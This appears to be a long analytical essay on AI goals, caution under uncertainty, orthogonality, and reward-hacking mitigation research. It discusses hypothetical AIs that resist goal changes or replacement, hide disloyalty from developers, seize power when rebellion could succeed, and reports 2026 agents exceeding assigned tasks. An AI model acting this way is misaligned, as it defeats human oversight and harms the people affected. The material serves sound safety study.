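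Humans may have this preference because of how they live. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explained the bets on Ellsberg's urn by arguing that people suspect a stranger of knowing more than they do, which is sensible because people sometimes cheat each other. Many human doubts about values also have causes particular to human life, and *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* lists several. Social rules and religions imply an absolute standard of conduct, so even unbelievers wonder whether one exists. People's own behaviour gives them conflicting evidence about what they want. Their goals change when they have children or gain status, and they may pretend to be open to persuasion because it helps them deal with others. Karnofsky likewise attributed effective altruists' moderation to the people rather than to their doctrine.

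The objection then has four steps:

1. Beliefs, including uncertain beliefs about values, don't determine what to do. An agent also needs preferences and a decision rule.
2. A rule that responds to unknown probabilities with caution expresses an attitude to the unknown.
3. Humans have this attitude because of their evolution and their life together.
4. A mind with a different history or different goals could lack it without being wrong about anything.

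The third step is speculative, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Even if caution has some other origin, a mind could still lack it.

### Intelligence and goals

The claim that a highly capable mind could lack human caution applies the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

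Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligent machine would share the values people associate with wisdom. These include humility and a lack of interest in material possessions, which are close to the restraint that premise 4 recommends. He thinks designers might be able to build a machine with such values, but that it is probably easier to build one that cares only about calculating digits of pi.

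Yudkowsky supports the orthogonality thesis by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and an agent could do the same planning unpaid because it wanted paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form is that it needs no odd defect or complication to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, so it could plan as well as the people the aliens pay. The same reasoning applies to caution: if the aliens paid people to choose plans only by their best possible outcome, people would know how to do it, so an agent could do it unpaid.

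These are claims about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that most pairings of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the much stronger claim that all pairings are about equally likely. The weaker claim is enough to refute the view that every intelligent agent would hold back when in doubt. But it doesn't predict how real AI systems will behave, which depends partly on whether training passes on human attitudes.

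### A maximiser with nothing to doubt

Some minds may lack the doubt as well as the caution. Yudkowsky argues that an agent can be uncertain about its values only relative to a higher-level utility function, which specifies what would make one set of values correct. The agent whose taste for cake depended on who shot whom had such a function. A paperclip maximiser counts paperclips whatever the world turns out to be like, so nothing it could learn would change its goal. Although it can be unsure where to find iron, it has no way to represent a doubt about whether paperclips matter.

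On Yudkowsky's account, such a machine only calculates how many paperclips will result from its actions, so it doesn't disagree with people about what is good. It makes the same calculation when it takes someone apart for raw materials and when it rewrites its own program. Since it never considers whether its goal is justified, its confidence is no evidence that it is. The orthogonality thesis therefore describes what an agent could do and leaves open what it ought to do. Someone who believes that every powerful agent ought to show restraint can accept that some of them wouldn't.

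### Other minds and unprecedented power

People who say that human restraint doesn't generalise may mean that minds unlike ours would lack it, or that nobody, human or otherwise, would keep it after gaining far more power than anyone has had before. A reply to one of these concerns may not answer the other.

The concern about power is that much of people's restraint depends on others being able to retaliate, refuse to deal with them or remove them from office. An agent without rivals would not face these checks. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates with people while this produces more digits of pi, and turns on them as soon as it expects more digits from destroying them. He also says that a machine facing rivals of similar power may have little room to expand, and that nobody fully understands the strategic considerations. An agent that nobody else could hope to trick would also have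 less reason to be suspicious of an urn with unknown contents.

Human designers still have their own reasons for caution, despite the concern about other minds. If they dislike taking chances with unknown odds, they can refuse to build a single-minded maximiser, whatever it would have preferred, but they can't rely on a machine to share their dislike. The concern about power applies to the designers themselves if they build a machine that does whatever they tell it.

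### Maximising is an attitude too

If beliefs don't determine a decision rule, they don't require an agent to maximise expected utility either. An agent with a range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 could settle on 0.6 and make only paperclips, but its evidence doesn't require this any more than it requires the even split. Acting as if it had a single probability is the maximiser's own way of responding to ignorance.

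Defenders of maximisation reply that it is the only rational rule. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, cites arguments from decision theory that a rational agent must assign a probability to every uncertainty. He applies them to uncertainty about the nature of morality, but admits that the right way to do so is unclear. One well-known argument is that a bookmaker could exploit an agent with inconsistent probabilities.

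Bostrom doesn't think this gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and may save a lot of effort. An agent that nobody can exploit has even less to fear from bookmakers, but it could still lose by chance, as the maximin agent did when it turned down two ordinary traders.

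One of the two attitudes might still be irrational for some other reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. The philosopher Sharon Street describes how such planning would go. Her character Hortense, who has the same indifference, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. An agent untroubled by unknown probabilities need not have this conflict, because it can maximise expected utility today and approve of that tomorrow.

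Caution and maximisation therefore both reflect preferences, which answers anyone who thinks that caution is a human quirk and maximisation is plain reason. It doesn't answer the concern about other minds, because a mind could have either preference.

### Whether a good reasoner would come to doubt its goal

Moral realists hold that there are objective facts about what is right or worth pursuing. If they are correct, a good enough reasoner might discover that making paperclips isn't worth destroying the planet, and its doubts about its goal would be a response to those facts. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue along these lines, though they don't call themselves realists. They think the standard argument that AI threatens human survival relies on two kinds of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which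 is the human kind to a greater degree. But in their view the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who accept the standard argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary, because a machine already has to look beyond the game to notice that it needs electricity. An adult who looks beyond a game of chess with a child may see that the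 point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could ask whether some goals are better than others. To answer, it needs a criterion, and the one it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which goal leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its current one. It won't conclude that killing everyone would be bad, because if "bad" means "fewer paperclips", that claim is false, and intelligent agents avoid false beliefs.

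The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until I find a worthier goal", with worth judged by some deeper standard. He acknowledges that this reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible, which is one of the points in dispute.

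Humans revise their goals. Someone who doesn't yet care about children, for example, may choose to become a parent because they expect to love their child. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may be a symptom of confusion: people don't know exactly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced by others. On this view, a machine that knew its goal would have no need to search. The realist's best evidence would then support the objection, but only if human goals come only from confusion, which is the point in dispute.

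Häggström writes that a superintelligent machine would be bound to act morally only if three claims are all true. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He is sceptical, but he doesn't give the combination a probability of zero.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. About 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 percent held both views. Dung expects realists to reject internalism more often than others do, so the true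 figure is probably below the 27 percent expected if the answers were unrelated.

Dung's main argument is that even strong internalism wouldn't make a machine behave well, because internalism is a claim about when to apply the term "moral judgement". A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and feel no inclination to act on them. A strong internalist would say that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, but that wouldn't change how she behaves. The same description wouldn't stop a machine that says killing is wrong from turning everyone into paperclips.

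The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If so, capable machines would usually be moral, though there could be exceptions. Dung replies that a machine could acquire all the skill in moral reasoning without the motive to use it. But he leaves open whether designers could use just any goal to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

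The dispute is unresolved. *The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if moral truths are self-motivating, they rule out a large part of the possible pairings of goal and intelligence. Bostrom holds that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths fully.

If moral realists are right about everything, a machine that discovered the true morality would stop doubting and might pursue that morality without limit. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which, if pleasure is all that matters, the machine would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Moral realism could therefore give any capable mind a reason to doubt a bad goal, which answers the concern about other minds,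 but it gives no lasting reason for restraint. The concern about power is greatest once an agent believes it has found the true morality.

### Working out what a goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, finds room for doubt in an ordinary goal. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether a staple counts, or a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one in a simulated world, or whether anything is still a paperclip once all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into paperclips. *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* adds the question of whether a paperclip in a quantum superposition of several states counts once or many times. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible needs answers to these questions, whatever its psychology, and its designers can't supply them all in advance.

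The machine must therefore learn part of its goal, which seems impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, because he considers it substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a machine whose goal both includes and excludes making tiny paperclips has to revise something. People also seem to reason like this. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value cheer over money, he may have found a better means to happiness or a better idea of what he wanted, and there may be no sharp line between the two.

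This gives even a paperclip machine something to doubt. Petersen then tries to show that the doubt leads to ethics. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out, and for software that can copy itself there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. If the machine's goals extend forward to its successors, he argues, they also extend back to its predecessors, including its human designers. The machine would consider why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. It would also find no sharp line between its designers' goals and other people's, so it would look for a goal that fits everyone's. Petersen thinks this is close to what ethical reasoning is.

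The step back to the designers is the weakest. An agent needs its successors to share its goal because they will carry it out, but it doesn't need its designers' approval. Their reasons for wanting paperclips therefore matter to it only if its goal already refers to them. A coherent agent can also have a terrible goal. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

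Petersen himself gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical. His argument has roughly six steps, and if they were independent, each would have to be about 82 percent likely to produce that figure. He concedes that the argument fails if somebody can specify a simple goal exactly, for example by fixing the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip. His most defensible claim is that an agent with a complicated goal will sometimes be unsure what the goal requires. The agent could still resolve that uncertainty in ways that people would hate.

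### Goals learned from examples

An agent that learns its goal from examples faces the same difficulty. Suppose a machine learns from a thousand labelled objects, and everything labelled "good" is both bent wire and able to hold paper together. The rules "bend wire" and "hold paper together" fit the examples equally well, but they give different answers for wire too small to hold anything. If the examples leave out k kinds of case, and each kind could be good or bad, then 2ᵏ rules fit the examples perfectly, which is 1,024 rules for ten kinds. A preference for simple rules would narrow the choice, but the examples don't supply that preference either. More intelligence wouldn't show which rule is right, so an alien or a machine has as much reason for doubt as a person.

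This reply also addresses unprecedented power. An agent with ordinary abilities mostly meets cases like those in its examples, but one that can redesign a planet constantly meets new kinds of case. So k grows with the agent's power, and so does the number of rules its examples can't distinguish.

However, the agent has this doubt only if it takes its goal to be whatever the examples were meant to convey. A machine that comes out of training with the rule "bend wire" can bend wire without any doubt, even if its designers do not know which rule it has learned.

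Even an agent that doubts its values needs a reason to respond with caution. Its utility function can provide one even if the agent doesn't dislike unknown probabilities, just as the doctor Jill was cautious because she gave John's death such a low value. Any mind that values things that are easier to destroy than to replace will be cautious for the same reason, and more power gives it more such things to lose. But by the orthogonality thesis, a mind need not value such things. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can replace almost anything it cares about by making more paperclips.

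### Whether built-in doubt would last

Designers who want a cautious machine could build the doubt into its goal, as Russell and Dewey proposed. A machine that can rewrite its own program could then remove the doubt, but Bostrom gives a reason to expect that it wouldn't, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it.

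An agent in doubt about its goal can have the same reason to refuse a pill that removes the doubt. Suppose the agent with the metal is 60 percent confident that its goal is to make paperclips, and can learn the answer by using up 10 units of metal. If it keeps its doubt, it will learn the answer and make 90 of the right good. If it takes a pill that makes it certain of paperclips, it will make 100 paperclips, but by its present beliefs these are worth only 60 on average, so it refuses the pill.

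This reason weakens as the agent learns. At 96 percent confidence, with no more evidence worth collecting, it will make 100 paperclips with or without the pill, so both choices are worth 96. Bostrom notes that an agent may delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. If there is one chance in a thousand that decisive evidence will turn up later, keeping the doubt is worth 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 units of metal. An agent that could save more than this by deleting the doubt would delete it, and would then ignore the decisive evidence if people later brought it.

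Caution that comes from a decision rule can survive self-modification too. The maximin agent with 80 pairs of paperclips and staples refused two trades that together would have left it with 100 pairs. Suppose someone offers it a pill that would make it assign a probability of 0.5 and accept both trades. If both traders come, the pill leaves it better off. If only the first one comes, the agent ends up with 140 paperclips and 40 staples, which could be worth as little as 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 40 = 70, less than the 80 it already has. An agent that isn't sure of both traders therefore refuses the pill. But an agent without caution has no reason to acquire it. One that already used a probability of 0.5 would refuse the opposite pill, because it would expect to miss good trades.

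Some agents do have reasons to change their goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. Häggström describes a more powerful machine that orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger machine threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser obeys, because that leads to more paperclips. Someone could put similar pressure on a machine to give up its doubts, though the danger would be greatest while the machine still had rivals.

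Building in doubt therefore offers an answer to the concern about other minds, because designers would be choosing what kind of mind to create. It answers the concern about power only if the doubt is part of the machine's final goals, because a machine that acts doubtful to get along with people can stop once it no longer needs them. A drawback of goal-content integrity is that a machine will protect a badly designed form of doubt as firmly as a good one.

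### Philosophical competence and alignment

The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised a different worry, that genuine doubt about values could turn an AI system against the people it serves. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a system good at philosophy would be unsure what values are and would have to take seriously some views that conflict with complete loyalty to humans. If there is an objective morality, it may require things that people don't want. If an agent's real values are those it would reach after long reflection, the system's may differ from any human's.

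Dai thinks a competent person who is unsure about morality should gather generally useful resources, use them after solving moral philosophy, and try to avoid moral catastrophes in the meantime. A competent AI system might reason the same way on its own behalf. Its doubt would then produce some restraint by leading it to avoid irreversible mistakes, but would also give it a reason to acquire power. For example, an agent unsure whether paperclips are good or bad has a reason to take over the factories before it finds out.

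Training might hide this conflict without resolving it. If training rewards a system for loyalty, the system might come to believe that there are no moral facts, because without moral facts its loyalty can't be a mistake. It might admit to doubt in general but never doubt its own values. It might also conclude that complete loyalty is unjustified and hide this conclusion from its developers. Deference raises the same difficulty, because a system that understood important matters better than people did would often have to accept corrections from people who were wrong.

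Dai was unsure how much weight to give this argument. One person who replied suggested dividing the work among different systems. Some would do philosophical research without seeing themselves as agents to whom the results apply, others would plan on behalf of people and institutions, and others would simply follow instructions. The person left open whether the conflict would reappear in such an arrangement.

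The argument assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can influence what it wants. Dung holds that moral understanding need not change motives. If he is right, a system could be an expert on metaethics and remain loyal, but its understanding wouldn't stop it from pursuing a bad goal. If such beliefs can change motives, a machine's reasoning might lead it to give up making paperclips or, just as easily, to stop obeying people.

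## Whether trained AI systems pursue one objective without restraint

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether training would produce a mind that pursues one goal without restraint. Developers train AI systems by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the system scores well on some measure. Training raises the score, but the finished system need not have the score as its goal. A robot trained to pick apples where all the apples are red may learn to pick red things instead, and would then fail in an orchard of green apples.

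### Selection against extreme behaviour

In 2023 the blogger titotal argued that trial-and-error training would weed out single-minded maximisers long before they could take over. Suppose a factory rewards a machine for producing red paint, and the machine learns that injuring workers raises its score, because blood is also red. The gain is brief, because its owners then switch it off and delete it. Greater harm would bring a stronger response. A machine that killed a thousand people would also get its programmers fired, and one that killed a million would bring heavy regulation on the whole field. Killing everyone would earn the highest score, but training that works by small improvements can't easily reach that strategy, because every slightly less extreme one ends in deletion.

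The blogger compares this process to dog breeding. Developers keep the machines that let people switch them off, then give those machines more computing power. By the time a machine could defeat humanity, it should have learned some rule against mass harm. A rule against killing more than a certain number of people is also simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing everybody.

Maximisers have practical disadvantages too. If asked which shopfront colour attracts the most customers, a maximiser might spend a year finding a shade 2 percent better than one another machine found in a few days. It also has trouble with routine upgrades. If the owners decide to switch from red paint to blue, a machine whose only goal is red paint has to resist, however poor its chances, while a machine without a fixed goal accepts the change.

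Suppose a machine values every litre of paint equally. It expects to make 1,000 more litres if it behaves, a million if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. It will rebel if its chance of success exceeds 0.1 percent. If its owners are about to replace it, it expects no more paint from behaving and will rebel however small its chance of success. Most such rebellions would fail and developers would learn from them, but they can't learn from one that succeeds. If a hundred machines rebelled and each had an independent 1 percent chance, the probability of at least one success would be 63 percent. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 0.01 percent. The argument therefore requires takeover to be extremely difficult, not just that most attempts fail.

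titotal states two assumptions: that AI improves fairly slowly, and that taking over the world is not trivially easy. AI has improved quickly since 2023, but no system has jumped from being able to harm one person to being able to conquer the world. Developers have been able to study and correct systems with intermediate abilities, so the first assumption has held in the sense the argument needs. Faster progress leaves fewer rounds of correction, however. The second assumption is still plausible for present systems, but it becomes weaker as they become more capable.

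The argument also relies on people punishing bad behaviour. A dictator might reward a military system for killing, and a company might ignore crimes that raise its share price. People also can't punish what they don't notice, and titotal accepts that training may favour harm that is small or well hidden. A patient maximiser could therefore survive by behaving well until it was likely to win. It would waste some effort on plotting. An upgrade might also force it to reveal itself, but only if it knew the upgrade would change its goal and saw no quieter way to prevent this.

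### Fixed goals and consistent choices

Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, doubts that an advanced AI would have a fixed goal. Much writing on AI risk assumes that one permanent goal directs all of an agent's abilities. Humans, whose goals change as they learn, don't seem to work this way.

Coherence arguments suggest that training will tend to produce AI systems that behave like maximisers of a single objective. They start from theorems that link consistent choices to maximising expected utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it might pay a penny for each exchange and end up with what it started with. Supporters conclude that training for competence will tend to remove such inconsistencies. One supporter argues that AI companies want systems that can reshape the world on their own as humans can, and that any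 such system would behave roughly like a maximiser. If so, the good behaviour of current systems shows only that the companies haven't yet built what they are aiming for.

The theorems alone predict very little, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. A rock, for example, maximises one that gives the highest value to behaving like a rock. To reach a worrying conclusion, supporters must also assume that the agent cares about future outcomes and hardly at all about how it brings them about. Many people refuse to lie or kill even when it would help them, and they still achieve a great deal. Those who want to be rich would gain little from working out exactly how much money would persuade them to commit murder.

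Critics of the coherence arguments expect AI systems to develop similar scruples, because others will be more willing to cooperate with an agent that visibly has them. Supporters reply that an agent needs to care about outcomes to overcome new obstacles, and that it might learn a narrower rule, such as being honest only with those who can detect a lie. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorems, so the dispute is about what training rewards. An agent with several conflicting goals could also be dangerous if it pursued them very capably and none of them involved people.

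### Imitation and reinforcement

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that a system's motives depend on where its abilities come from. Today's language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so they mostly do what a person would do in similar circumstances. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to learn by reinforcement, without this direct imitation, as he thinks the human brain does. By default, he argues, such a system would pursue its goals ruthlessly and treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

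His example is a man called Ahmed who queues for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but she doesn't want to join him unless she already likes ice cream. Most people react differently because they also want to fit in. A reinforcement learner could understand what Ahmed wants and feels without caring about it, just as a hunter can predict what an animal will do.

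To show how much current models owe to imitation, Byrnes offers some guesses about a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Predicting text | 0.1 percent |
| Feedback from people or other AI systems | 1 percent |
| Reinforcement on problems with checkable answers | 30 percent |

Predicting text supplies about 95 percent of the improvement, counted in powers of ten. Byrnes therefore finds it reasonable to believe that current models are mostly as friendly as they seem. He would worry more if reinforcement learning supplied a larger share.

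Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into three types: friendly behaviour that stays friendly, friendly behaviour that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else. Suppose the shares are 60, 6 and 34 percent. Training that rewards friendliness removes the third type, so the first two make up 91 and 9 percent of what remains. It can't change the ratio between them, because they look the same during training. Rewarding success by any means can then increase the share of treacherous behaviour. Byrnes bases this last step partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that newer models lie and cheat more. Some of that cheating came from faulty training exercises, which developers can fix, but he doesn't know whether such fixes could remove the problem entirely.

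Byrnes and titotal agree that punishment can teach a system to behave well while people are able to punish it, but they disagree about what it will do once they can't. According to titotal, the system has learned a simple rule against harm and will keep following it. Byrnes denies that an agent that cooperates in the 95 percent of situations where cooperation serves its interests will also cooperate in the other 5 percent. "Do whatever works best" is also a simple rule, and an agent following it would cooperate in the 95 percent and betray people in the other 5 percent. Simplicity therefore doesn't settle which rule training is likely to produce.

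Even if Byrnes is right, a ruthless agent need not be single-minded. In his view, human brains also learn by reinforcement, yet people want many different things, and most care about others because they have innate social drives. Designers might be able to write a reward function that gives a machine similar drives, but he says nobody yet knows how. His argument is a clearer reason to expect indifference to people than to expect devotion to one objective.

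In 2026 several AI companies reported that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, in some cases reaching other organisations' systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of these incidents and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how an evaluation scored them. Such incidents show that trained agents can pursue a narrow aim past limits people have set, but they don't show that the agents carry one lasting goal from task to task.

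### Motivations that are safe without being human

Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that an AI's motivations could be safe without being very human. If a machine is going to take control of the future and optimise it, people need its values to match theirs very closely. A machine that reliably refuses to take control doesn't have to meet this standard. It might care mainly about elegant proofs, have no feeling for friendship or beauty, and still reject every opportunity to seize power. But developers can only observe how it behaves when a takeover would fail, and have to predict from this how it will behave when one could succeed.

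Carlsmith later helped write the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes the character the company wants them to have. Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with humility and to spread its confidence over several ethical views. If Claude has doubts about a task, it should normally raise them or decline to continue, and avoid drastic action on its own. It should suspect its reasoning if the conclusion conflicts seriously with values most people share.

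To keep Claude under human control, Anthropic asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, rather than relying on this uncertainty. Anthropic wants this priority to hold however confident Claude is in its own judgement, which avoids the problem of fully updated deference. The instruction mainly reflects Anthropic's own doubt, since imperfect training could give a model bad values without the company or the model noticing. However, the constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and only a model's behaviour can show how far training has achieved it.

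### The sign of the uncertainty term

Designers can also build their doubts into the reward itself. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second system that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings, but it also incurs a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty and r(y) is the reward for answer y, the ideal result is

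new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A small β lets the model move a long way towards high-scoring answers, including answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what should replace r(y) when the reward model supplies a range of possible rewards with probabilities. One approach is to imagine an adversary who can replace these probabilities with worse ones, but who incurs a penalty, also of strength β, for departing from the originals. The effective reward is then

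−β × log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards. If these follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

Uncertainty therefore lowers the reward, and lowers it more when β is small and the model is freer to exploit mistakes.

The other approach gives the opposite result. It shifts the rewards so that none is above zero, treats e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is good, and averages that probability over the possible rewards. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, a wider spread of rewards raises the average. For a normal distribution, the effective reward becomes μ + σ²/(2β), although e^(r/β) is then only informally a probability, because a normal distribution has no highest value.

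Suppose a model originally gives two answers equally often. The familiar answer has a mean reward of 5 and a variance of 1, and the unusual one has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4.

| Rule | Familiar answer | Unusual answer | Chance of the unusual answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only, β = 1 | 5 | 6 | 73 percent |
| Mean minus σ²/(2β), β = 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 38 percent |
| Mean plus σ²/(2β), β = 1 | 5.5 | 8 | 92 percent |
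| Mean minus σ²/(2β), β = 10 | 4.95 | 5.8 | 52 percent |

The designer's beliefs about the two answers are the same in every row. Whether those beliefs make the model more or less cautious depends on the rule the designer chooses, as one would expect from the objection to premise 4. Hahami and colleagues recommend the minus sign to prevent a model from exploiting errors in its reward, but they justify it by the wish to protect against the worst case, not by the uncertainty alone.

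Their formula also connects several rules that developers already use. As β grows large, the pessimistic reward approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward, as in maximin. Between these extremes, the Gaussian version can be inaccurate. Suppose eight out of ten reward models score an answer 5 and two score it 0, so that the mean is 4 and the variance is 4. With β = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives −4, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the exact formula gives about 0.4. With five reward models, the estimate of the variance typically has an error of about 71 percent. The result is theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues report no experiment on whether their choice of penalty works better than others.

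### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested a form of maximin. They start with a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that arise under the reference policy. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, and the method trains an agent to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest reward.

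Suppose G is the agent's average gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and D measures how differently the two behave. The agent's improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

For an agent with G = 2, D = 5 and r = 0.9, this guarantees a gain of 1.36. If r is 0.3, the agent could end up 0.35 worse than the reference policy. The method therefore allows larger departures from familiar behaviour when the proxy is better. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that does things the reference policy never does, because the correlation provides no information about those actions.

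Liu and colleagues tried the method in five simulated settings. In the traffic setting, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. In the pandemic setting, the proxy left out political costs. The other three settings were blood-glucose control, a grid in which an agent waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on the ratings of a small reward model and tested on those of a much larger one. They mainly compared the method with ORPO, an earlier method that relies on a single proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. They rescaled all rewards so that the reference policy scores zero.

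| Setting | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agent had a better worst case than ORPO in every setting, but it was trained to improve that quantity. Its true reward was lower than ORPO's in three of the five settings. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because it used the value of r that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't normally know. Some of the improvement in the worst case came from measuring departures from the reference policy more accurately. With better measurement, ORPO's worst case in traffic improved to −13,500. In the tomato setting its worst case was −1.1,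 better than max-min's, but it more often entered situations that never arose under the reference policy, and the worst-case figures leave those out.

All five max-min agents scored below zero in the worst case. An agent that solved the maximin problem exactly could never do so, because the reference policy scores zero under every reward function in the set. A designer who cared only about the worst case would have done better to keep the reference policy. In traffic, an agent trained on the assumption that r was 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330 when r really was 0.9, while one trained for 0.3 had a worst case of −22 on the same test. An exact solution for 0.9 would have had the better worst case, so the training must have fallen well short of an exact solution.

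Liu and colleagues also tried a version in which the designer lists the features the true reward could depend on. Its worst-case results were 0.20 in the traffic setting and 0.65 in the pandemic setting. These results fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they tested it against rewards that used the true features, some of which were missing from the list. Like the maximin agent with the metal, this version was protected mainly against possibilities that someone had thought to include.

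### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Another way to use uncertainty is to reduce the estimated value of doubtful actions. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's average estimated value by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement. One is disagreement among the agent's five estimates of the action's value, and the other is disagreement among three simulated human raters. With the settings in the experiments, the score is

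estimated value / (1 + model disagreement + rater disagreement).

An action with an estimated value of 4 and a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 1.33, so the agent would prefer an undisputed action worth 2. But when estimated values are negative, the formula makes the agent prefer uncertain actions to equally bad undisputed ones. An undisputed action worth −4 scores −4, while an action with the same estimated value and a total disagreement of 1 scores −2.

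Singha tested the method on grids where an agent earns 10 for reaching a goal but can also collect 4 each time it visits a trap, which the true objective penalises. On the largest grid, with three traps, an agent trained with DQN, a standard learning method, made about 4,290 trap visits in the last hundred episodes of training. The discounting agent made 274, or 93.6 percent fewer. Three methods that constrain learning in other ways did no better than DQN. A second table for the same grid and period gives 141 visits for the baseline and 10 for the discounting agent. The proportions are similar, but the paper doesn't explain why the totals differ.

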